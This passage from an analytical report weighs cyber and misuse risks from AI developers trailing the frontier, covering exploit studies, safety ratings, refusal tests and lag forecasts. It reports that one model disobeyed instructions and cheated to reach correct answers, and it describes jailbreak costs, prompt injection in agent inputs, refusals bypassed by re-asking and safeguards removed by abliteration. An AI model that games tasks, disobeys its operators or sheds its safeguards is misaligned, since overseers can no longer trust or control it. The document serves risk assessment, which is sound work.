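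The defenders also missed some flaws. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes flaws that the model found in the browser, including one that automated testing had missed for years. In November, OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Most of these may be too subtle for a trailing model to find, in which case the leaders are still ahead of the attackers. But Firefox is one of the most carefully examined programs in the world, and less popular software probably has many more flaws that no strong model has looked for.

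### Epoch AI's Firefox study

A trailing model does not need to find a flaw if someone else has already pointed it out. Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can read a security fix before the update that contains it reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of this delay, known as the patch gap.

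The Epoch AI team tried to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. They gave GLM-5.3 a realistic offline environment, up to 48 hours per version of Firefox, and only information that was public when that version came out. The model produced working attacks on all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on the user's computer.

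The result weakens the argument that stronger models protect people from weaker ones. When a leading model helps Mozilla find and fix a flaw, attackers can learn from the published fix where to look, and a follower's model can then exploit a flaw it might never have found on its own. More fixes make Firefox safer in the long run, but each one briefly puts users at extra risk until the update reaches them.

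Epoch spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including preliminary tests and building the environment, so the results do not show that anyone with $1,000 can now break into Firefox. The total comes to at least $17,000 for each of the six versions, though an attacker who had paid for the preparation once could reuse it. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so the next attacks should be harder. Since several of the attacks shared this flaw, the six successes are weaker evidence than six unrelated ones would be. Even so, months after Mozilla had begun to search the code with Mythos Preview, Firefox still contained a flaw that a trailing model's attack could use.

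Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed, although Epoch spent about $100,000 on them too. Epoch does not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. Epoch tested one kind of attack on two browsers and makes no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

GLM-5.3's six out of six is not comparable with Mythos Preview's eight out of 18, because Epoch counted versions of the browser and Anthropic counted individual patches. GLM-5.3 could attack a version without turning every fix in the upcoming release into an exploit, so its higher score does not mean that it had overtaken Mythos.

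Software companies can close much of the patch gap without better AI. Epoch recommends keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and getting updates to users sooner. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. Keeping fixes private would help less as models get better at reading finished software without its source code, as Mythos Preview did with Windows.

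Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a more radical possibility, in which organisations use AI agents to find and patch flaws in the software they run without waiting for the vendor. That could remove most of the delay. But a patch the vendor has never tested could make a hospital's systems fail, so the organisations that patch most slowly today may also be the last to adopt this.

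### Who gains more from open models?

Defenders can use trailing developers' models too. They can run an open-weight model on their own machines, adapt it to their own software and keep sensitive data in-house. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more.

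Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated and thinks developers should not release dangerous abilities openly. He argues that hospitals cannot adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

Delangue's argument fits browser makers, cloud companies and large software platforms, where a few skilled people can protect millions of users at once. Papadatos's fits hospitals, water companies and small businesses, which must install their own updates with few staff. Criminals can choose their targets, so they will tend to attack the second group, which a strong average defence will not help much. Both men also have a stake in the answer, since Hugging Face's business depends on open models and SaferAI campaigns for tighter controls.

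The balance between attackers and defenders also depends on which models each could use before the release. Organisations in Project Glasswing already had a stronger model than GLM-5.3, so the open release added little to their defences. It helped attackers and the many defenders outside the programme more, because they had no such access. This is a reason to give trusted defenders wider access to the leading models, whatever one thinks of open weights.

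*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by Concordia AI with Z.ai, treats a society's resilience as part of the danger threshold. Risk depends on the model's abilities, who can get it and where they can use it, and the threshold depends on whether society can absorb that risk. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country that patches quickly but not in one that patches slowly. This is a sensible way to compare risks, but a developer cannot choose which countries download its weights.

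### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers focus on this risk, and compares models with earlier technologies such as search engines. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise defines danger thresholds by how much a model would add to existing tools, and predicts that the thresholds will change as society adapts.

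Whether a model is still dangerous depends heavily on what it is compared with. The best measure of the harm from releasing GLM-5.3 is how much it adds to the models that attackers could already get, such as Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 adds a great deal to what a criminal could do with a search engine. Comparing it with Mythos Preview is misleading because, although GLM-5.3 adds no ability that Mythos Preview lacks, Anthropic did not let criminals use Mythos Preview.

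Tse and colleagues instead base the scrutiny of open models on their distance from the closed frontier. They recommend intensive testing and outside audits for open models that exceed the closed frontier, standard evaluations for those level with it, and lighter measures, including industry self-governance, for those well below it. But if the leading developers restrict a dangerous ability, a model well below the frontier may be the first that criminals can use for it. Tse and colleagues also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, which is hard to reconcile with lighter measures for trailing models. Z.ai would benefit from those lighter measures whenever its models were far enough behind.

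Marginal risk becomes harder to interpret when many developers cross the same threshold. The first accessible model that can do something dangerous has a large marginal risk, but the tenth has a small one because attackers already have nine alternatives. If every developer compares its model only with the previous one released, each release can look harmless while the total danger keeps rising. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope and advises against comparing a new model with every model already available, since some of those lack adequate safeguards.

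Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each developer of a dangerous model has a 10% chance per year of letting it fall into the wrong hands, through theft or weak safeguards, and that these chances are independent. With *n* developers, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9^*n*. That is 10% with one developer, 27% with three and 65% with ten. Removing any one of the ten would lower the chance by less than four percentage points, even though together they bring it to 65%.

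Real failures are not independent. Attackers look for the weakest developer, and a single trick may work on several models. If one developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model whose safeguards are easy to remove, the chance of failure is already 100%, and the other nine developers add nothing on this measure. They could still make matters worse by offering a model that is cheaper or easier to use.

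Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available before modern chatbots, keeps small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed and gives a better estimate of the total danger. It is less useful for judging whether blocking one more release would help. Regulators need both estimates, and they need to know how each developer releases its models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes estimating the harm that would occur without AI, then the harm that AI adds, based on both the model's abilities and the conditions of its release. Biological danger, which a lag does least to reduce, is also among the hardest to measure, and the paper found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold for it.

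### Loss of control and AI research

A trailing model is less likely to escape human control than a leading one, because it is less capable and its overseers can learn from what went wrong with earlier models. They may also be able to use stronger models to monitor it. Toner does not apply the adaptation argument to loss of control at the frontier, because society has long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than humans. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse, but they say they will add it if such evidence appears.

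Trailing models can disobey instructions. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly did so, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) also reports the violations. In separate tests, the model completed three of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once. Neither result shows a model attacking anyone against its operator's wishes, but together they make it unsafe to assume that only frontier models will have control problems, especially if a trailing developer has not learned how the leaders dealt with them.

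Passive loss of control depends even less on a model's rank. Bernardi and colleagues describe companies, governments and armies handing decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, until people can no longer properly oversee those decisions. A cheap trailing model used in thousands of offices could contribute more to this than an expensive leading one.

Automated AI research is closer to a pure frontier-first risk. A leader that automates its research may reach abilities that nobody has encountered before, while a follower that does the same a year later mostly reaches levels the leaders have already passed. Automation could still help the follower catch up faster, and trailing developers have begun to automate parts of the work. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes two of Moonshot's demonstrations with Kimi K3. The model wrote a compiler, software that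 translates programs into instructions for AI chips, which matched or beat a standard one on the supported tests. It also designed a chip for a very small AI model in a 48-hour run without human help. These were the company's own examples, and Clark notes that Moonshot did not mention using the compiler to train K3. If automated research took a follower past the leaders, the frontier-first risks would come from that developer.

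### The effect of a year's lag

The table gives estimates of how much less dangerous a model is if it reaches a dangerous ability a year after the leaders, compared with the first model to have that ability.

| Danger | Kind of risk | Does being a year behind lower it? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Absolute | Little | Better DNA screening, vaccines and disease monitoring within the year |
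| Attacks using flaws not yet public | Relative | Often, in well-maintained software | Whether a stronger model has found the same flaws first |
| Attacks using published flaws | Relative | Little where users patch slowly | How soon updates reach users |
| A system that resists human control | Frontier-first | Yes, probably a lot | Whether the follower learns from the leaders' failures |
| Gradual handover of decisions to AI | Mostly absolute | Little | How widely people use the model |
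| AI that speeds up AI research | Frontier-first | Yes, while the follower stays behind | Whether automated research closes the lag |

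## Do trailing developers have weaker safeguards?

Trailing developers usually have weaker safeguards than the leaders, but a company's capability rank is only a rough guide to its safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI do best in most comparisons. Below them, safeguard rankings have little to do with capability. Google, a leading developer, has done as badly as trailing companies on some tests, and Meta's published safety practices are better than those of rivals with equally capable models. Whether a company publishes its weights matters more, because anyone who downloads a model can remove most of its safeguards, and the company cannot take the model back.

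### Company ratings

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies in the domains they knew best. They graded against fixed standards, not against the other companies, and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the domain scores. A C counts as 2.0 and an F as 0.

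The table gives the overall results and three of the six domains. The index lists SpaceXAI under its old name, xAI.

| Developer | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
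| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- |
| SpaceXAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The three leading developers ranked highest, though none of them did well. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, which sets out how a company will identify and limit catastrophic risks. SpaceXAI fell from fourth to seventh. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in its testing, and the company had no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. The three failing companies are American, Chinese and French, so nationality does not explain the pattern.

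The current-harms domain comes closest to measuring how the models behave, although it also counts lawsuits and military contracts. Z.ai and Alibaba scored only slightly behind OpenAI and Google there, and ahead of Meta. Z.ai and Alibaba failed on risk assessment because the reviewers found almost no information about how either company tests for dangerous abilities. A company can apparently release a fairly well-behaved model while disclosing very little about its testing.

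SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The best framework was therefore much further from full marks than from the worst framework. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 51%. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

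### What the ratings miss

These ratings depend on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot easily tell poor practice from poor transparency and has to assume official reports are true. It could not assess how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because they rarely publish that information. Stelling and colleagues checked whether companies had made commitments in writing, but not whether they kept them.

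Companies also score higher on the index for cooperating with the institute. The five companies that answered its survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gave the reviewers more to credit, and taking part is itself one of the 37 indicators. The agreement between the two ratings is also weaker evidence than it looks, because SaferAI gave the institute its own criteria and evidence on safety frameworks.

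Both ratings leave out some of the most important trailing developers. The institute did not grade Moonshot or Amazon. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral had no framework of their own to score, although Z.ai has helped Concordia AI write one for open-weight models in general.

Companies can also weaken their written commitments. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models become too dangerous, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A careless trailing developer could therefore weaken safeguards at more careful companies too.

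### When GLM-5.2 refuses

Testing a model directly avoids most of these problems. Testers have looked especially closely at Z.ai's GLM-5.2, but their results seem to conflict. According to The Next Web, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks in its evaluation, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. CAISI, however, found that GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious cyber requests it received.

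The results most likely differ because the testers framed their requests differently. CAISI wrote 30 single requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. CAISI also gave the model ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench, with up to 300 turns for each. These tasks had no openly malicious framing, and GLM-5.2 never refused. SaferAI's cyber tasks were probably closer to this kind. If so, both groups found that GLM-5.2's refusals depend more on whether a request states a bad intention than on the work itself, which means an attacker can avoid them just by leaving out the reason.

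The two biology results are harder to reconcile. GLM-5.2 declined some of CAISI's sensitive questions, answering fewer than the other Chinese models tested but far more than the American ones. SaferAI recorded no refusals. Dual-use work has legitimate purposes by definition, so SaferAI's tasks may have looked more like ordinary research.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested the American models with their companies' filters switched on. This makes the comparison unequal as a test of refusal training but realistic as a test of misuse risk, because a criminal could also avoid any filters on Z.ai's service by running the weights elsewhere. Safeguards on open-weight models also barely interfered with AISI's July cyber tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times.

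More refusals are not always better, because security staff write exploits to test their own systems, and a model that refuses SaferAI's tasks would probably refuse theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic address this by requiring organisations to register before using the models most capable of writing exploits, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Registration only works while the company controls access to the model.

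GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking. CAISI hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that the model handled as an agent, and none of 31 publicly available attacks succeeded. Against attacks tailored to each model, it resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American models. However, the security company F5 reports that GLM-5.2 ranked fourth of 31 models on capability but 24th on a security index. F5 sells protection against such attacks, so CAISI's result deserves more weight.

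### Why open release is hard to undo

Refusal tests show how easily someone can misuse a model through prompts alone, but an attacker has other options when the weights are open. Monitoring, filters and account bans do not apply to a downloaded copy. Refusal training stays in the weights, but AISI says it is often easy to reverse. An attacker can train the model further on examples of it complying, or use abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edits the weights to suppress it.

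CAISI therefore treats its refusal results for open models as a lower bound on the danger. A commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point goes further and argues that people can probably remove the guardrails from every open-weight model. It recommends testing how well a model resists abliteration before release, and placing obligations on companies that host models for others. Few people own enough hardware to run a model with nearly three trillion parameters, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so hosting companies could be a useful check on the largest models, but not on those that run on a laptop.

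If someone finds a new jailbreak in a closed model, its developer can block it, often without customers noticing. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but attackers can keep using the old one, so safety work on these models is most valuable before release.

Z.ai did some of this with GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios, and then released the weights under a permissive licence. Two weeks is enough to find an obvious fault in the model and perhaps to warn some software makers, but many organisations take months to install a security update. The delay also did not change what attackers could eventually do with the model.

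### Moonshot's attempt to remove the skill itself

Moonshot tried to keep Kimi K3.1 Pro from learning some hacking skills. This safeguard might last longer than refusals, because removing a model's refusals does not give it skills it never learned.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro: Near the Frontier* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training progressed. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

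Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. In its internal test, a model receives a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, in software such as the Linux kernel. The model has three attempts to run code of its choice on the target. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

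Filtering therefore undid only a small part of the improvement. The unfiltered version gained 57.2 points over K3, and filtering removed 9.5 of them, or about a sixth. That share slightly understates the effect, because points are harder to gain near the top of a test. K3 solved 0.5 tasks for every one it failed, compared with 4.3 for the released model and 9.5 for the unfiltered version. In log odds, filtering removed just over a quarter of the gain.

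An attacker could make up for much of this by trying more often. If all the tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, a score of 90.5% in three attempts would mean that each attempt succeeds 54% of the time, and a score of 81% would mean 43%. The released model would then need four or five attempts to match what the uncut version does in three. This estimate is optimistic for the attacker, because real tasks vary in difficulty and extra attempts help less with the hardest ones.

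The effect was probably so small because hacking and ordinary programming overlap a great deal. A model that can understand a large program and work out why it crashes already has much of what it needs to exploit a flaw. Moonshot also started filtering late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. Filtering from the start of training might do more. Filtering might also work better in biology, where some of the dangerous knowledge is more specialised and a model can do without it in most other work. Moonshot's experiment does not test either possibility.

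It also doesn't test how easily someone could restore the skill. Anyone with the weights can train the model on security material, and the score of the version that kept the skill gives an idea of what they might regain. This training would take more data, expertise and computing power than removing refusals, so removing the skill is likely to stop some casual attackers but not a well-funded group.

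All of these figures come from Moonshot, but the British government has since tested the released model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the model matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks and refused none of the cyber tasks. The model was therefore still very capable of cyberattacks after the filtering, though AISI could not measure how much the filtering helped because it had no unfiltered version for comparison.

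Moonshot justified the release partly by saying that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, so its weights would not extend the frontier of cyber ability. But those closed models come with filters and account bans. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an open model, scored 85.7% on the same test by Moonshot's count, so on this evidence K3.1 Pro added little to what open models could already do. An attacker put off by Moonshot's cuts could use DeepSeek's model instead.

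Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison. Few developers reveal how dangerous their model would be without a safeguard, and an outside auditor would want this kind of evidence.

### Closed models with weak safeguards

Keeping the weights private makes strong safeguards possible, but some companies have not built them. The nonprofit FAR.AI attacked four closed models with the same automated toolkit, which combined known jailbreak techniques into several hundred thousand prompts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each model. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cyber.

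SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 had the weakest safeguards in FAR.AI's tests. An attack that worked in every field cost $58 to find, and one for cyber alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the same method would cost more than $14,000. These figures are for an attacker who puts in little effort. A skilled attacker would find more jailbreaks, and FAR.AI does not regard Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol as secure.

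Grok's result fits the idea that trailing developers have weaker safeguards. Gemini's seems to contradict it, but Google's standing as a leader was in doubt that summer. Older tests are better evidence against a simple link between rank and safeguards. Gemini 3 Pro was at the frontier when it came out in November 2025, but XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* found that the model's rate of safe answers fell to about 60% on one set of adversarial tests with images, roughly the same as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stayed safe about 97% of the time under adversarial image testing. The accompanying paper, Ma, Wang and colleagues' *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (2026), found weaknesses under attack in models from both leading and trailing companies.

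The Future of Life Institute (2025) collected results in November 2025 that show the same division among the leaders. On HarmBench, which measures how well a model resists harmful requests, GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.65, almost the same as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 0.66, while DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.47 and Grok 4 scored 0.40. On a set of simpler safety questions, every model scored at least 0.92. Most developers can evidently train a model to refuse an obvious request, but their models differ in how well they resist more determined attempts.

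FAR.AI says every weakness it found already has a known defence in use at another company. Safeguards therefore depend on investment as well as technical ability, which helps explain how a company like Meta can improve its safety rating without reaching the frontier.

### How well does rank predict safeguards?

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree: it is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Across all nine companies, the correlation between the institute's safety scores and Epoch AI's capability scores from September is about 0.8, with Google placed third on capability. This suggests that a company's capability rank is a good predictor of its safety rank.

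Most of that correlation comes from the difference between the three leaders and everyone else. Among the six trailing companies it is only about 0.3, and it falls to about −0.3 without Mistral, which ranks last in both capability and safety. With so few companies, neither number is distinguishable from chance, but they give no reason to think that the more capable trailing companies are safer. Meta and DeepSeek had the same capability score, yet Meta's safety score was almost three times as high. Z.ai had the second-best safety score of the six and the second-lowest capability score.

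Rank helps in guessing whether a company belongs with Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is a poor way to decide which of the others needs checking. It is more useful to know whether a company's weights are public, which helps predict how long any safeguard will last, and to test directly how well the safeguards work now. Moonshot is the trailing developer closest to the frontier, but the institute has not graded it, and its newest model refused none of AISI's cyber tasks.

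## Will trailing developers be capable of significant risk a year from now?

Trailing developers will almost certainly be capable of posing significant risk in December 2027, because they already are in cyber. By then their best models will probably have passed today's leading models, unless their lag behind the leaders more than doubles. Those models will probably be able to give expert-level written advice in biology, though it is unclear how much that would help someone make a weapon. A severe loss of control is less likely to start with a trailing developer than with a leading one.

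### Testing the forecast on Mythos Preview

The simplest way to forecast when a trailing developer will reach a given level of ability is to add the lag to the date when a leading model reached it. Claude Mythos Preview is a good test case because enough time has passed to check the result. Anthropic (2026) published its system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, on 7 April. Estimates of the lag range from about four to ten months, so a trailing developer should match Mythos Preview between early August 2026 and early February 2027.

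Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, a week into that period, and published the weights two weeks later. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Broader tests show less clearly whether GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview. AsiaOne reported in October that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models in Irregular's simulated attacks, but the leading developers had released newer models since April. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also gives a lag for GLM-5.3. Counting that lag back from the article's publication in October would put GLM-5.3 level with the leading models of March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August would put it level with those of January or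 February, short of Mythos Preview.

Kimi K3.1 Pro gives firmer evidence. In AISI's December test, it matched Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks with stronger defences than the older ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, released on 9 June, was modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks. Moonshot had therefore probably matched Mythos Preview by the time it published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, almost seven months after Mythos Preview appeared in April. AISI thinks its earlier estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag has broadly held.

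The next table shows four recent matches. The lags run to the day when the trailing developer published its weights.

| Leading model | Date | Trailing model | Test | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | GLM-5.3 | Building exploits | 4.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three simulated networks | 4.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Amazon Ergo | General index | 5.7 |
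| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 2.1 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was more than twice as far behind on the simulated networks as on the general index, so a forecast of cyber capability should use lags measured on cyber tasks. None of these tests included Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, so we can't yet tell whether it fits the forecast.

Kimi K3 failed to achieve arbitrary code execution when CAISI and AISI tested it in July. This also fits, because July was only three months after Mythos Preview.

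Mythos Preview may have been unusually hard for trailing developers to match. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* pooled several public cyber tests in May and found the model less than a month ahead of the existing trend. Epoch AI reviewed the evidence in June and put the model's ability to exploit flaws about seven months ahead. Both could be right, since few of the tests Point Estimate pooled require a model to build a complete exploit. If Epoch is right, a follower improving at the old pace would have needed its usual lag plus about seven months to catch up, yet Z.ai took less than five months in total. Open-weight models have now largely repeated the leaders' April jump, though AISI was unwilling in July to predict that they would.

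Mythos Preview also improved after its announcement. The April version completed "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated corporate network, in three of ten attempts and never completed a harder network called "Cooling Tower". A newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). AISI tested K3.1 Pro on different networks, so it is unclear whether a trailing model can complete Cooling Tower yet.

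### From the November frontier to December 2027

The best public models in November 2026 were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If trailing developers are four to ten months behind, they would match these models between March and September 2027. The central estimate of a six-month lag puts the match in May.

If the same lags hold, by December 2027 the followers will have reached the level that the leaders reach between February and August 2027, which is three to nine months of progress beyond the November models. The followers would still be below the November level only if the lag exceeded 13 months.

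The followers' own rate of progress gives a partly independent check. On the index Raschka used, Moonshot was 31 points behind Fable 5.2 in early December. The leaders gained about 14 points between 9 June and 1 September, or five a month. At that pace, Moonshot would catch up with Fable 5.2 in May 2027. At the leaders' faster average pace from June to November, about nine points a month, it would catch up in February.

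The ECI suggests a later date. The best open-weight model in Epoch AI's data from July 2025, an Alibaba Qwen model, scored 145.8, and Kimi K3 scored 157.3 a year later. At 11.5 points a year, the followers would reach Fable 5.1's score of 166 in about April 2027. Each further point would add about a month, so if the November models were eight points higher, the followers would not match them until the end of 2027. These dates are probably too late, because they start from Kimi K3 and ignore the improvement in K3.1 Pro, but they are a good reason not to treat September as a firm limit.

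### What the forecast assumes

The forecast mainly assumes that past lags predict future ones. The evidence for cyber is thin, since the two matches in the table come from two companies within three months of each other. A new training method that followers couldn't work out might make the next lag much longer. Something like this happened in the early years of chatbots. Cloutier and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 2, the strongest open model of mid-2023, 39.9 on a set of tests where GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, and open models took another year to close that gap. Developers of open models have copied more recent advances much faster, but a similar delay is the most plausible way for the forecast to be wrong.

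It also assumes that models with equal benchmark scores are equally able to do harm. Kimi K3 is a reason to doubt this, because it was close to the leading models in general ability but failed at the most serious kind of exploit. Testing the dangerous skill directly reduces this problem, but still doesn't show what criminals will do with a model.

By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is only weak evidence of safety, because victims may take months to notice an attack and investigators may be unable to tell which model an attacker ran on private hardware. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert saw the lack of attributed attacks as weakening the case for banning open models.

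A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, which some people called "Black October", followed later that month. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described it as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. Companies that respond to attacks were strained, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. But Lambert noted that cryptocurrency companies have a long history of being hacked, and a disclosed vulnerability is not an attack. These events show that defenders are under pressure, but they don't show that trailing models caused it.

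High running costs could also keep people from using a capable model to do harm. In April, Lambert guessed in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that a model on the scale of Mythos might have eight trillion parameters and need around 100 high-end chips, at about $10,000 a day. That would have kept most criminals from using it. But GLM-5.3 has only 320 billion parameters, and Epoch AI used it to attack Firefox for about $1,000 per version. Cost is therefore a weaker barrier than it seemed in the spring.

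### What could make the lag longer

The followers' lag can grow even if they keep improving at the same rate. Suppose that both groups gain 14 ECI points a year and the followers are six months, or 7 points, behind. If the leaders doubled their pace and the followers kept theirs, after a year the lag would be nine months and the gap 21 points. The followers would still reach today's frontier six months from now. A danger that doesn't depend on what other models can do, such as help with a pathogen, would therefore arrive later only if the followers themselves slowed down.

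Leaders can limit access to their best models, which gives followers less to distil. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, but GLM-5.3 still came close to it on exploits within five months. One possible reason is that OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale on 23 April. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on CyberGym, against 83.1% for Mythos Preview. Holding a model back probably does little to slow followers if a competitor sells one nearly as good.

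**AI that speeds up research** could lengthen the lag the most, because the leaders have the best models and the most computing power for experiments. Epoch AI's data up to September showed little sign of this, as the frontier had risen in a straight line for two years. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online discussion of Mythos Preview, makes a similar point about Anthropic, noting that Claude Opus 4.7 stayed on the company's earlier trend. But Opus 4.7 came out only nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement, so it is an early test of whether Mythos sped up Anthropic's work. The leaders have also been releasing models more often. Cloutier and colleagues count one every 51 days on average since 2025, compared with every 120 days in the period before, though more frequent releases could each be smaller.

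**Computing power, data and money are concentrated among the leading developers.** In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert was surprised that the leaders' advantage in computing power had not already widened their lead. He expects them to draw ahead, partly because they can train on feedback from millions of users. That feedback should matter more for office work than for hacking, since developers can use public code to train models to program.

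Lambert also expected Chinese open-weight developers to have trouble raising money as early as late 2026. That would slow the followers themselves, with effects on their models three to nine months later, during 2027. One developer's failure would not stop the group, however. *Red Lines* (2026), a study of the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models. Even if they all failed, there would still be Amazon, whose Ergo was only 177 days behind on Raschka's index in December.

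Better account checks and bans would make it harder for trailing developers to distil leading models by training on their answers. Lambert does not expect these measures to decide the balance between open and closed models. The measures would probably lengthen the lag a little, especially for companies that depend heavily on distillation.

**Chip controls.** Pukar Hamal, who runs the company SecurityPal AI, told Axios (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026) that China lacks the chips and data to build a competitive frontier model. But some restricted chips may be reaching Chinese developers despite the controls. According to The Decoder, the American government alleges that Moonshot had restricted Nvidia GB300s. If the allegation is true, stricter enforcement could slow Moonshot more than the present rules have, though only gradually, because a company can keep using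 the chips it already has.

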